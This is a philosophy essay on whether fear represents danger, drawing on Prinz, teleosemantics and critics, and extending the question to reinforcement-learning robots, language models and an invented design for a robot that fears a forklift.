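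This answers part of Tappolet's objection. It explains why natural selection would keep a detector that is usually wrong, and it shows that the alarm carries some information about danger, since it raises the chance of danger from 1% to nearly 9%. But a state can be useful without representing danger. If nine alarms in ten occur when nothing is dangerous, then something else, such as a sudden noise or a long thin shape, accompanies the alarm far more regularly than danger does. If a state's content depends on what reliably causes it, the alarm seems more likely to represent the noise or the shape than danger.

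Millikan's version handles false alarms better. On her version, the state stands for whatever made fleeing worthwhile when it helped, however rarely that was. The 95 escapes, not the 990 needless flights, explain why the animal's descendants still have the detector. So Tappolet's point may be a reason to prefer Millikan's version to Dretske's rather than to give up teleosemantics.

If an alarm worth acting on at such low odds represented only a chance of danger, most alarms would be correct. But the postman's fear of the shih tzu would be correct too, as long as the dog had looked risky when he first saw it.

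### Whether tracking danger is representing it

Griffiths accepts that fear tracks danger, but he thinks Lazarus's core relational themes describe only ecological significance, or how an organism's surroundings matter to it. The theme for shame, for example, is having failed to live up to an ideal of oneself. A person's low-level appraisal may respond only to signs that he ranks below whoever he is talking to, while his conscious thoughts may be about dishonour. The theme describes what the appraisal and the thoughts both track, even though it doesn't match either of them.

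We could still say that low-level and high-level appraisal both represent the theme because both evolved to respond to it. Griffiths objects that this makes them sound like two ways of doing one job. Low-level appraisal gets the body ready early and seldom misses a threat, whereas high-level appraisal is more accurate and supports longer-term plans. He also thinks that having such a function falls well short of the aboutness of human thought. A frog's fly detector has one, which he considers at most an early step towards aboutness.

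Prinz can agree with much of this. He also denies that a person must use the concept of danger to be frightened, and his distinction between content and structure allows a state to represent danger without describing it. The remaining dispute is whether having the function of tracking danger is enough to make a state about danger.

Griffiths prefers to say that emotions track affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers a particular organism. He uses an analysis by Scarantino, in which the surface of a pond affords mosquito larvae a place to hang while they breathe. It doesn't afford this to a human infant, or to the larvae once someone pours petrol on the water. Some affordances are things that may happen to an organism, such as the fall that a weak branch affords an orang-utan. In these terms, a dog may afford the postman a bite, and an open gate may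 afford him an escape.

The review of Prinz's *Gut Reactions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions whether we can specify the formal object of fear, the property all frightening things share, without mentioning flight. Perhaps they share only the fact that it is appropriate to flee from them. But some dangers are impossible to flee, and it still seems fitting to fear them. Describing a dog as something that could bite a postman avoids this difficulty, since being bitten is something that happens to him, whatever he does about it.

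Schroeter and colleagues argue that we should attribute content to a state only if the content helps to explain something. Some bacteria, for example, contain structures that line up with the earth's magnetic field and so steer them down towards the oxygen-poor water they need to survive. Once we know how the field turns the bacterium and how its tail drives it forward, we have explained its movements. Saying that the structures represent magnetic north, oxygen-poor water or safety adds nothing to that explanation.

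By that standard, someone who says that fear represents danger has to show three things:

- that fear contains an internal component which combines with a representation of the dog;
- that this component can be accurate or inaccurate in itself, and not only because an observer finds it helpful to describe it that way;
- that it represents danger, and not something simpler such as bared teeth.

Schroeter and colleagues claim only that nobody has yet shown all this, not that they have refuted the view. Grzankowski's umbrella example shows that it isn't enough for fear to be appropriate when there is danger.

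One reply is that fear is less like the frog's detector than it seems. The flies a frog eats look much alike, so "speck" covers them all. But Prinz lists things that naturally frighten people, such as looming objects, snakes, loud noises, screams and the smell of a predator, and these have no look or sound in common. An explanation that mentioned only these cues would need a long list, and learning keeps adding to it, as when people with a phobia of spiders react to masked words. Danger seems to explain why the items are on the list. Schroeter and colleagues could say that danger explains only the list's history, like the nutrients in the ice cream. That is a good answer if the list is fixed at birth, but it is less convincing if an animal revises the list whenever something hurts it, because then we need to mention harm to predict what it will fear next.

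### Registering without perceiving

Even if fear tracks danger, it may not be a perception of danger. Herzberg (2019), in *Can Emotional Feelings Represent Significant Relations?*, applies the philosopher Tyler Burge's distinction between perceiving something and merely registering it. A salmon finds its way back to its home stream by comparing the chemicals that reach different parts of its body. This takes some computation, but the salmon doesn't have to represent the stream. Vision, by contrast, works out stable features of objects, such as their size and shape, from constantly changing light. Burge calls these abilities perceptual constancies and treats them as the mark of perception.

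Prinz argues that fear is a perception because danger systematically triggers it through a system for receiving information. Herzberg answers that states that only register things also meet this condition. Prinz would need to show that the system behind emotional feelings has a constancy for danger. Herzberg finds it hard to see how one could have developed, because dangers are extremely varied and several causal steps separate any of them from the feeling.

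Herzberg also turns the comparison with dogs against Prinz. Someone who looks at a dog sees its fur but not its genome. By the same reasoning, someone who is afraid feels her heart race but doesn't feel the danger. At best, he says, her feeling refers to danger roughly as a name refers to a person. Another difficulty is that danger is a relation, here between the postman and the dog, and to perceive a relation one has to perceive at least one of the things it relates. The feeling of a pounding heart doesn't present the dog, and may not present the postman either.

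These are good objections to calling fear a perception of danger, but they do less to show that fear doesn't stand for danger at all, since a name can stand for something without presenting it to anyone. Herzberg also suggests two ways the postman's feeling could be linked to the dog. The feeling might combine with what he sees, much as the sense of balance combines with sight when a tilted person judges whether a glowing line in the dark is upright. Or it might activate his concept of fear, which has slots for who is in danger and from what. Herzberg prefers the second suggestion, but it applies only to creatures that have the concept, so it can't explain how a mouse fears a cat.

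Pineda (2015), in *Emotions, Appraisals, and Embodied Appraisals*, thinks Prinz has the order of events wrong. A racing heart is useful because it gets an animal ready to run. On Prinz's theory the heart races first and the fear follows, so the animal's body prepares for danger before anything in the animal represents danger. This also makes it hard to say what fear evolved to do, because natural selection favours traits for their effects, and the bodily changes that make escape possible have already happened by the time the fear begins.

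Prinz could reply that the mere sight of a snake is enough to prepare the body, and that the fear then helps the animal decide what to do next. But some state in the brain must connect the sight of a snake, the sound of a scream and the smell of a predator to the heart. Danger triggers this state, which presumably evolved to respond to danger. By Prinz's own definition, then, it seems to represent danger before the body has changed. This is a problem for his claim that the appraisal is embodied, but teleosemantics can assign the content to the earlier state.

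### Why it should feel like this

Ballard (2024), in *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value*, objects that Prinz makes the connection between an emotion's feeling and what it represents arbitrary. Prinz compares emotions to the beep of a gadget that warns drivers of police radar. The gadget could have buzzed or flashed instead, and the beep could have meant that no radar was nearby. Ballard thinks an emotion's feeling suits what it represents. Disgust, for example, feels suited to foul things, and it would be strange for the same feeling to represent beauty.

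An obvious reply is that disgust makes people want to keep away, which is appropriate for sludge but not for a beautiful view. Ballard answers by imagining a creature that feels what we would call revulsion when it looks at a mountain range. Its state nevertheless represents the mountains as beautiful, and the creature gazes at them and takes photographs, as we do when we are awed. The feeling still seems wrong, even though everything the creature does is appropriate.

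The example works only if the feeling of an emotion can be separated from the urge to act. Ballard mentions a chain smoker who can't resist lighting his fiftieth cigarette of the day but expects no pleasure from it, and readers who pity Anna Karenina but aren't moved to help her. Prinz could say that fear is harder to separate this way. If the feeling of fear is mostly the feeling of a body preparing to escape, then it suits danger because bodies prepare to escape when they are in danger. To separate the two, we would have to imagine someone whose body was tensing to run but who felt it doing something else. Ballard doubts that the feeling consists only of bodily sensations, since it is also unpleasant, and a person could feel his heart race and his hands tremble without minding.

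He tentatively suggests that emotions resemble what they represent, as a map shares the layout of a town, but admits that he can't yet say what the resemblance would be. He also accepts that his objection doesn't refute Prinz's account of content, which might be true but incomplete. The visitor's state may still stand for danger, but the account doesn't explain why standing for danger should feel as it does.

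In later work with Daniel Shargel, Prinz raised a related complaint about his own theory. If content depends only on what a state tracks, then an emotion's bodily character makes no difference to its content, and a state with no connection to the body could represent the same thing. Ballard replies that a connection can be contingent without being arbitrary. A duck's call could have had another name, but "quack" is not an arbitrary word for it. He suggests that the body is important in fear because it prepares the person for the danger that the fear represents, even if something else could have represented that danger.

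### Function without content

In *Truly Enactive Emotion*, Hutto proposes keeping most of Prinz's theory but removing representation from it. He thinks evolution can aim an organism's responses at particular things, such as a frog's strike at flies or a mouse's fear at threats. But in his view, a state that guides a response without representing how things are has no content and can't be true or false. He calls his version teleosemiotics and applies it only to basic responses, and he accepts that people also have thoughts with content.

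On this view the frog's state has no content, so there is no need to choose between the fly, the speck and the food. The view also changes what is wrong with fearing a harmless dog. Hutto likes that Prinz's theory makes sense of emotions that don't fit the situation, such as the sadness alcohol can cause when nobody has lost anything. Without appealing to content, he can still say that such an emotion has misfired, but only in the way a cough does when there is nothing in the throat. That may be a fair description of the visitor, who knows she is safe, but it seems too weak for the postman who runs from a shih tzu, because he appears to be wrong about the dog.

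Matthew Ratcliffe objected to Prinz that a theory that applies equally to people and smoke alarms can't tell us much about emotional experience. Hutto replies that people and alarms respond to different things in different ways, and that these details matter. He also relies on a definition from the philosopher Evan Thompson that restricts even basic minds to living systems that maintain themselves. This definition would exclude thermostats, but also most other machines, whatever their states did, so it needs a separate argument.

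### Cochrane's valent representations

Prinz adds a "valence marker" to explain why fear makes people act. Pineda describes this marker as an inner command, which for negative emotions is "less of this!" Fear is then a bodily perception that represents danger, together with a command to end that state.

In *The Emotional Mind* (2018), Tom Cochrane combines the two in a single state, the valent representation. As Hatzimoysis explains in *Valent Representation* (2024), this state has the function of detecting some condition, and it directly triggers a response that tends to increase or reduce that condition, with no other representation in between. Cochrane builds on Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, which Griffiths also has in mind when he says that low-level appraisal is action-oriented.

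Cochrane uses the response to help settle what the state is about. In his example, a creature grabs whatever food is in front of it, and its state is about the thing that the grabbing tends to move. We can extend this to the postman, who backs away from the dog, not from his own heartbeat. His response therefore gives his fear a target, which Prinz's embodied appraisal alone lacks.

It also shows that the problem of the frog is narrower than it looked. "Fly", "speck" and "food" all describe one object, and the frog aims its tongue at that object whichever description we choose. Similarly, it may be clear that a fear is directed at a particular dog, but unclear whether it represents the dog as dangerous or only as something with bared teeth.

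Hatzimoysis doubts that states of this kind are common outside very simple organisms. His clearest examples include a clam that burrows deeper when it detects traces of crabs eating other clams, and the wild lima bean. When insects attack the bean's leaves, the leaves give off a chemical that makes them and nearby leaves release sugar, which attracts ants that defend the plant. More complex animals, such as rattlesnakes and wrens, seem able to check whether a signal is accurate, or to accept the information without doing what the signal calls for. Hatzimoysis thinks this requires them to represent how things are separately from what to do.

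Cochrane could answer that these animals are like Griffiths's footballer, whose restraint doesn't show that his low-level appraisal has separate parts. The lima bean is a harder case because it meets Cochrane's definition by detecting an attack and responding in a way that reduces it, yet hardly anyone would say a bean plant is afraid of insects. Cochrane doesn't say so either, because he treats emotions as much more elaborate states that develop from valent representations.

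## Whether a machine's state can have such a function, with or without a body

A frog's visual state can be about food because frogs that had the state ate well and left offspring. A machine has no ancestors that survived by escaping predators, so if one of its states has the function of tracking danger, the state must have got that function in some other way. The state's content may also be what philosophers call "derived", meaning that the state has it only because of what someone else thinks or intends, as with ink on a page. Content that doesn't depend on an interpreter in this way is called "original". The smoke detector in Prinz's example seems to have only derived content.

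### What a designer can give

Suppose an engineer adds a variable to a robot's software, names it "danger" and writes a rule that raises it whenever the camera detects a dog. If the dog is harmless, the variable is inaccurate, but it would have been accurate if she had meant it only to record that a dog is present. So its content seems to depend on what she intended.

In 1990, Stevan Harnad illustrated the general difficulty with someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. That person can go from one string of characters to another forever without learning what any of them is about. In the same way, the symbols in a program seem to mean something only to the people who read them. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether this is also true of today's neural networks, which compute with long lists of numbers instead of symbols.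 They separate the question of how a state got its content from whether it has any without an interpreter. If a breeder keeps only the puppies that bark at strangers, she is the reason her dogs bark at strangers, but their alarm is about strangers whether or not she interprets it that way. Similarly, an engineer can set up a process that gives a state its content without choosing the content herself.

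Dretske thought learning was the process that mattered. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, reports Daniel Dennett's objection that it is unclear why learning should count when design and evolution do not. Butlin answers that if design counted, thermostats would be agents, and that an agent plausibly needs some independence from what its designers knew. The "danger" variable has no such independence, because it responds only to what the engineer already thought dangerous.

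### Selection among variants

She could instead build a thousand controllers with random differences and test them in a yard with dogs. She would copy the ones that come back undamaged, make small random changes to the copies, and repeat this many times. The surviving controllers might eventually have an internal state that becomes active near dogs and turns the wheels away from them.

On the standard view of biological function, a trait's function is whatever its past instances did that explains why the trait still exists. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping blood kept animals with hearts alive. By this standard, the controllers' state has the function of avoiding damage, and it represents whatever threatens to cause damage. The engineer never had to think of such a state, so its content is about as original as a mouse's. But she chose what to select for, and if she had kept the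 controllers that left the dogs calmest, a very similar state might have had the function of tracking what upsets dogs.

Something can persist because of an effect it has without that effect being its function. Butlin mentions a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Nicholas Shea avoids cases like this by tying functions to particular kinds of process. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) lists three: natural selection, contributing to the persistence of a single organism or system, and learning from feedback.

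All these accounts make content depend on history. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random starting values happen to match those of a trained language model exactly. It would produce the same text, but they hold that its states would be about nothing, because nothing had selected them. If they are right, examining a machine's present workings is not enough to show whether its states have content. An ordinary copy of a trained model differs because it presumably inherits the original's history, much as a kitten inherits a cat's.

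### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, after each one. It gradually learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. In a method called Q-learning, which Butlin explains, the program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, it shifts this estimate in the direction of an error:

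R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards.

Suppose a robot opens a gate and crosses a yard, where a dog bites it, and its bumper registers the bite as a reward of −10. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, that all estimates start at zero, that each error shifts an estimate by half the error's size, and that the robot's only option in the yard is to cross it. After the first bite, the estimate for crossing the yard is −5. On the next visit, opening the gate brings no reward but leads to the yard, which is now worth −5. The error is therefore 0.9 × −5 = −4.5, and the estimate for opening the gate drops to −2.25 before the dog does anything. After enough visits, the robot will leave the gate shut if another action has a higher estimate.

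Whichever internal state registers the dog and produces this caution has persisted because it helped the robot avoid bites. Nobody told the robot that dogs matter, so the content again looks original. The content is harder to identify, because the bites changed the robot only through a numerical reward. Perhaps the state represents low reward, in which case it would be accurate even if a faulty bumper sent −10 whenever it rained. The frog and the speck raise the same problem. Shea's answer, as Williams reports it, is that flies, or nutritious things, explain why frogs kept snapping, rather than small black shapes. By the same reasoning, the bites explain why the robot's rewards were low, so the state represents the threat of a bite. If the engineer had typed in each reward by hand, her disapproval would have explained the low rewards, and the state might represent only what she disapproves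 of.

Butlin also distinguishes having parts with functions from having goals. The image classifier AlexNet learned by labelling pictures and then receiving the correct labels. A pattern of activity inside it may have the function of detecting pandas, but AlexNet has no goals, because its labels never affected which picture came next and it couldn't learn to use such effects. The robot has learned to leave the gate shut because of what would happen later, and Butlin thinks learning of this kind gives a whole system goals. Fear prepares an animal for harm that hasn't happened yet, so a machine that couldn't learn about later consequences would be a poor candidate for fear.

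Suppose the engineer trains a second robot on recordings of the first, correcting it whenever it moves differently. It may end up avoiding dogs just as well. Butlin argues that such a mimic is not an agent, because its own training was never sensitive to the consequences of its movements. Training preserved its internal state near dogs because that state helped it match the first robot's movements, including any mistakes. The two robots could behave identically even though only the first has a state whose function is to track bites.

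### The frightened character

A language model first learns to imitate human writing. In pre-training, it predicts the next token in a text, which is a word or a piece of one, and the training procedure adjusts the model to predict the real token better. Suppose that in many stories a dog jumps over a gate and a man screams or runs. The model may form an internal state that is active in passages like these and makes "screamed" more probable.

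Bender and Koller's thought experiment, discussed by Williams and by Coelho Mollo and Millière, suggests that this state does not represent danger. An octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the patterns in their messages, and eventually answers one of them in the other's place. Its answers make sense to the castaway, but it has never come across the things the messages mention, such as coconuts, and seems to know only which signals follow which.

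Williams explains that the training matters because pre-training corrects only mistakes about what people write, so it can't select against an answer for being false. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong, but pre-training wouldn't correct it because people would still write "Warsaw".

Suppose Tom is terrified of a toy dog in one story and happily pats a rabid dog in another. A state whose function is to predict Tom's words should be active only in the first story, and a state that tracks danger only in the second. If the model's state is active only in the first, its function is to predict what a frightened character will say. It doesn't represent danger just because frightened characters are usually in danger.

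But Tom may well get bitten in the second story, and a model that assigns this a high probability will predict the text better. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point more generally. They call next-token prediction a model's proximate function, and argue that the model can also acquire "ultimate" functions that concern the world. There are far more ways of describing a situation than there are situations, so keeping track of the situation is often more efficient than memorising sentences.

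Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers found that its internal activity encoded which squares were "mine", "yours" or empty. When they changed that activity to flip a square from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière say this argument is more controversial than their argument about later training, and that games are a special case because their rules are so strict. Stories about dogs follow much looser rules. Even if a model tracks the danger Tom is in, the danger is in a described scene, and the state performs its function equally well if neither Tom nor the dog ever existed.

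Williams proposes a way to test whether a model relies on the structure of the world or on the statistics of words. Researchers would adjust its internal states to match one or the other more closely and see which adjustment helps more. Danger would suit this test because word statistics often do not match the real risk. Sharks, for instance, appear in many frightening sentences, though mosquitoes kill far more people. For a model with only pre-training, "helps" has to mean that its predictions become more probable, not that its answers become more accurate. Williams points out that a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues measured accuracy, although its models had been trained only to predict text. The study found that models got worse at naming the right country when their internal states for city names were pushed away from the cities' real positions. It did not compare this effect with that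 of disturbing word statistics.

What a model can learn from text is also limited. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) defines two states of the world as linguistically equivalent if no text could ever distinguish them. If people would write the same things about a dangerous dog and a harmless one, learning to predict text does not require a model to distinguish them, whereas a postman could learn the difference by being bitten.

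### Whether the link to danger is borrowed

A model trained only on text learns about danger only from what people have written. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think this makes its content derived. Most people know of enriched uranium only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium. On this view, a language model is one more link in a chain of testimony. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise suggests that if a model's states refer to anything, they do so because people's use of words to refer to things has left traces in language, which training turns into stable numerical relations.

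Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of grounding matters but holds that the problem remains unsolved. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models develop states that track features of the world, but objects that a state can match the world without representing it. It also objects that models acquire these states by predicting text, without the action and inquiry that many theories of meaning require.

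The issue probably can't be avoided by saying that "danger" gets its meaning in a model from its relations to other words, such as "harm" and "flee". *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) finds a view of this kind insufficient even for logical words, because "and" joins two thoughts only if both already have content.

The comparison with uranium explains how a model's states could be linked to danger, but not how they could have the function of tracking it. Someone who has only read about uranium can still use that knowledge to stay away from it, whereas a model that only predicts text can't use the information for anything else.

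### What later training changes

Developers usually train a chatbot further after pre-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as the reward. Raters typically look for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Williams agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that this training changes what the model's states are for, because success now depends partly on how things are in the world.

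Harmlessness matters most for fear. If an internal state makes a model less likely to tell someone to mix bleach with ammonia, and training preserves the state because that advice would hurt people, there is a fair case that the state represents danger and not just talk of danger. But where raters can't tell a safe answer from one that only sounds safe, training will favour whatever sounds safe, and the state's function will be more limited.

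Further training may also give a model goals. Butlin argued in 2022 that models with only pre-training are not agents. He said that to produce one word for the sake of later ones, a system needs training in which its outputs affect its later inputs, and some way to evaluate whole sequences. Reinforcement learning on complete answers seems to provide both. Training on long tasks with tools would provide them more clearly, since a file the model deletes is still missing at later steps. A state that persisted because it prevented mistakes like deleting a needed file would track a threat to the task.

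Even so, a chatbot that writes nervously may be using a state that originally helped it predict nervous people during pre-training. Discussing the emotion representations that Anthropic found in Claude, pauldfr similarly argues in *What does it mean to have a mind?* that if a model plays a role that it represents through concepts such as stress, we would expect activating the concept to produce stressed behaviour.

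In a comment on a later blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour, and that a human judges success for both controllers and language models. This similarity may be a reason to accept that such controllers have a little content, rather than to deny that language models have any. Coelho Mollo and Millière never claimed that a system with content must also have understanding or a mind.

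### Whose danger it is

So far the danger has been to Tom, to a chatbot's user or to a task, but when the postman fears the dog, he is usually the one in danger. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) object that defining intelligence as achieving goals leaves open whose goals they are. They think an intelligent agent should aim to preserve itself, as living things do through homeostasis, which keeps conditions such as body temperature within survivable limits. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes their proposal as building a robot that can sense danger to its own existence and would then have to develop feelings to guide its survival.

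*The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that nothing is good or bad for a system unless its valuations are grounded in its own persistence. On this view, rewards and preference data come from engineers, so a machine can conform to them perfectly and still have no valuations of its own.

The rival view is that goals or rewards are enough. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) bases emotion on the error in the formula above. If things turn out worse for the agent's goals than it expected, the error and the emotion are both negative. On this view, the robot at the gate has something to lose even if a bite couldn't destroy it.

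One reason to prefer the first view is that an engineer could reverse the sign of the robot's reward. Bites would then count as successes, and nothing about the robot would make this a mistake. A robot that depended on its own intact body would soon stop working if it sought out bites, whatever its engineer wanted. Such a robot could also acquire functions through the second of Shea's processes, because a state that helped keep it running would have that as its function, even if nobody scored the robot's behaviour.

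Even so, danger need not threaten the survival of whatever signals it. Hatzimoysis describes bacteria that burst when a rival kills them, releasing a danger signal that strengthens their neighbours' defences, though the danger can no longer threaten the dead cell. People also fear for their children, or fear failing exams, when their own survival is not at risk. Self-preservation therefore seems to be only one way of having something at stake, though it is probably the one most relevant to the postman's fear.

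Reward alone seems too weak a standard, since almost any program that adjusts a number would then have something at stake. Shea suggests a stricter one in *Representation and Agency*, arguing that agents characteristically have ways of keeping their goals coherent, so that one action doesn't undo what another was meant to achieve. A robot that guards its battery and then drains it for no reason has at most a weak stake in keeping it charged.

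A model that only predicts text has very little at stake by any of these standards. It may write that it fears being shut down, because characters in stories say such things, but warning of threats to the model was never the reason training preserved any of its internal states.

### What could stand in for a racing heart

To have fear as Prinz describes it, a machine would need changes that danger reliably causes and that prepare it to act, and a state whose function is to detect danger through those changes. The changes need not be biological, and in a robot they might be stiffer joints, more power to the motors and more computing time for processing camera images.

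*Intrinsic Robotic Introspection* (2020) describes a robot that receives a compressed summary of activity in its own neural network while it learns to approach, grasp and retract. With this information, the robot's estimates of future reward settled after about 500 of 2,000 training episodes. The experiment suggests that a machine can use signals about its own internal condition. But the summary covered the network's activity in general, and nothing gave it the function of detecting danger.

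Adding a body to a language model is not enough to give its states such a function. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a robot carries them out, but the robot's successes and failures never change the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. They think differently of RT-2 because its training connected images and instructions to successful robot actions, which could select states for tracking features of the physical world.

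Training a model on recordings of bodies would not be enough either. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that learns to predict recordings of people's sights, sounds and movements. If the recordings included heartbeats, the model might develop a detailed stand-in for a racing heart. But the stand-in's function would be to predict someone else's heartbeat, just as the text model's state predicts Tom's scream.

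A machine without any such changes could still represent danger, but it would lack an embodied appraisal. Adding a variable called "heart rate" that copies the danger score would not give it one unless the variable also changed what the machine is ready to do.

### Questions for a candidate state

Whether a machine's state represents danger depends partly on what would have happened during training if the state had tracked something else. If training would have preserved the state just as well when it tracked words expressing fear, a rater's approval or a faulty sensor's readings, the claim that it represents danger is doubtful. It also matters which stage of training produced the state, because later training may or may not have given it a new function.

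A state's function may also depend on what uses it. Williams repeats Shea's example of neurons whose colours happen to match some pattern in the world. The colours represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that the systems that use a state help to determine its function. If one part of a robot uses a state to reverse the wheels and another uses it to choose words, the state may have a different function in each. In a machine that combines a language model with memory and tools, the state's content may belong to the whole system rather than to the model.

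The judge should also ask who or what would be worse off if the state failed, and whether they would still be worse off if the engineers changed the reward. A chatbot's state may accurately represent danger to its user without representing any danger to the chatbot.

Finally, "danger" may not accurately describe what the state represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a machine with an alien training history might have contents that don't match human concepts. A state that is active for dogs, cliffs and bleach might also be active for misspelt names, if all of them lowered reward in training. Testing it only on things that people find dangerous would not reveal this.

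## How to build a machine that fears an object

Suppose an engineer looks after a yard where a small delivery robot works alongside a forklift, and she wants the robot to fear the forklift. The example and its numbers are invented. She wants a state directed at the forklift, as the postman's fear is directed at its target, so a robot that simply avoided anything large and fast would not be enough. The state should also change what the robot is ready to do without the robot having to reason first.

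DeLancey's theory of emotion offers an engineer some encouragement. A review, *On DeLancey's The Passionate Engines* (2025), lists artificial intelligence among the major issues his book takes up. His account of fear suggests why robots are a sensible place to start. If basic fear is an affect program directed at a concrete object, it requires a way to detect and represent things, and a body that can prepare for them, but it doesn't require propositions. An engineer could therefore build it before building anything that reasons. Someone would still have to show that the robot's program is enough like an animal's to count as the same type of state.

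### The specification

Her design has five steps:

1. Detect signs of danger quickly, from simple cues.
2. Track individual objects over time.
3. Attach a danger value to the tracked object.
4. Let that value redirect attention and prepare action.
5. Limit what the planner, the part that chooses goals and routes, can override.

For quick detection, the robot can use the time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A forklift that is 6 metres away and approaching at 3 metres per second is 2 seconds from a collision. The robot can work this out before it has identified the object. Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, use the same cue in a control system for simulated self-driving cars. Their system marks a neighbouring vehicle as risky if it is near, getting nearer and close to colliding. It then works out how hard the car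 would have to brake for that vehicle:

v² / 2(d − m)

Here v is the closing speed, d is the distance and m is the smallest acceptable gap. If m is 1.5 metres, the yard robot would have to slow down by 3² / (2 × 4.5) = 1 metre per second every second.

To track the forklift, the robot records its position, speed and appearance, and keeps the record when the forklift disappears behind a stack of pallets. The label "forklift" is not enough, because two forklifts would share it. Robots often lack such records. *Instance-Enriched Semantic Maps for Visual Language Navigation* (Hong, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in existing systems that navigate by following instructions in ordinary language.

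The danger value, a, starts at 0 in every record. Each time an object comes within one second of hitting the robot, the robot updates that object's value:

a ← a + 0.3(1 − a)

Each near-collision with an object raises its value, a, by 30% of the remaining gap between a and 1. Three near-collisions with the forklift take its value from 0 to 0.30, then 0.51, then 0.657. After n near-collisions the value is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, so the early ones raise it most and it never reaches 1. The engineer wrote this rule, but she didn't choose the forklift as the object to get a high value. If a swan had charged the robot three times, the swan's value would be 0.657. There is therefore more reason to say the value is about danger than if she had typed it in herself, though she did decide what counts as a near-collision.

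A robot that imagined the crash it had just avoided would be doing something like counterfactual thinking, or thinking about what might have been. The review of DeLancey recommends recent research on such thinking as support for the core arguments of his book. The one-second limit lets the yard robot learn from a near-collision without imagining anything.

Suppose that once the value passes 0.5, the sight of the forklift keeps the camera on it, sends extra power to the motors and makes the robot plan a wider path around it. These changes should get stronger as the forklift approaches, and not depend only on whether it is there. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that fears a stimulus as such will try to minimise its presence, which is a poor way to deal with other vehicles on a road. The yard robot also has to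 work beside the forklift, so it can't leave whenever the forklift arrives.

The danger value should not choose the robot's movements by itself. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes a robot on a grid that always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest fear value. The robot starts on square A, at 0.1, and its best neighbour is square B, at 0.3. B's other neighbours are at 0.4, so the robot returns to A and goes back and forth forever. The engineer avoids this by letting the danger value interrupt and prepare the robot while the planner still decides where it goes.

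The planner can hold the robot in place or choose its route around the forklift. It can't change the danger value or switch off the preparations, since a state that always followed the planner's conclusions would behave like a belief. So the value needs another way to fall. Suppose each uneventful pass close to the forklift multiplies it by 0.9. Three such passes would lower it from 0.657 to 0.48, just under the threshold.

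### Three robots and one forklift

The engineer could respond to the same near-collisions in other ways. We can compare three robots that each nearly collided with the forklift three times at the north gate.

The alarm robot has a single danger number for the whole yard, now 0.657. The tagging robot follows the specification, so it stores 0.657 in the forklift's record. The sentence robot stores the sentence "the forklift will hit me", with a confidence of 0.657, and passes it to a program that draws inferences. Given that anything the forklift hits needs repair, the robot concludes that it will probably need repair and books a workshop slot.

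One test is to have a driver move the forklift to the loading bay overnight. In the morning, the alarm robot is as wary at the north gate as at the bay, and as wary of the bins as of the forklift. The tagging robot crosses the north gate normally and becomes wary when it sees the forklift at the bay. The sentence robot also adjusts, because its sentence is about the forklift and its planner can look up where the forklift is. This test identifies the alarm robot but doesn't tell the other two apart.

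The engineer should **replace the forklift with a lookalike** twice, once while the robots watch and once out of their sight. If the robots see an identical forklift drive in while the old one is still there, the tagging robot opens a new record with a value of 0 and stays wary only of the original. If it were equally wary of both, it would fear forklifts in general, which would still be a fear with an object, as a fear of dogs is. If the swap happens out of sight, the tagging robot will probably take the new forklift for the old one and treat it as dangerous. The alarm robot can't mistake one forklift for the other, because nothing in it represents either of them. The sentence robot's result depends on what "the forklift" refers to. If the phrase is tied to a tracked record, the robot behaves like the tagging robot. If it means whichever forklift is in the yard, the prediction applies to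 the new one as soon as the original leaves.

**The engineer tells the planner that the forklift's engine has been removed.** The forks should also be on the ground, so that nothing can fall on the robot. The engineer first checks that the planner is using the information, for instance by asking it whether the forklift can move a pallet today. The sentence robot then drops its sentence, cancels the repair and drives past. The tagging robot's planner also treats the forklift as harmless, but its camera still turns toward the forklift and its motors still get ready to retreat. It reacts much like the visitor watching the viper through glass. Three passes without incident would calm it, though being told about the engine didn't. The alarm robot also stays wary, but of everything rather than the forklift in particular.

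**One test is whether the content can be negated or recombined.** The sentence robot can represent that the forklift will not hit the robot, or that the robot will hit the forklift. The tagging robot can do neither. A value of 0 in the forklift's record means that the robot doesn't fear the forklift, and there is no record for "not the forklift". But the value can appear in the swan's record instead, which might suggest that "forklift, 0.657" is a simple sentence. Whether it is one depends on whether other systems use the number as information, as with the two robots that backed away from a dog, but the target is the forklift in either case.

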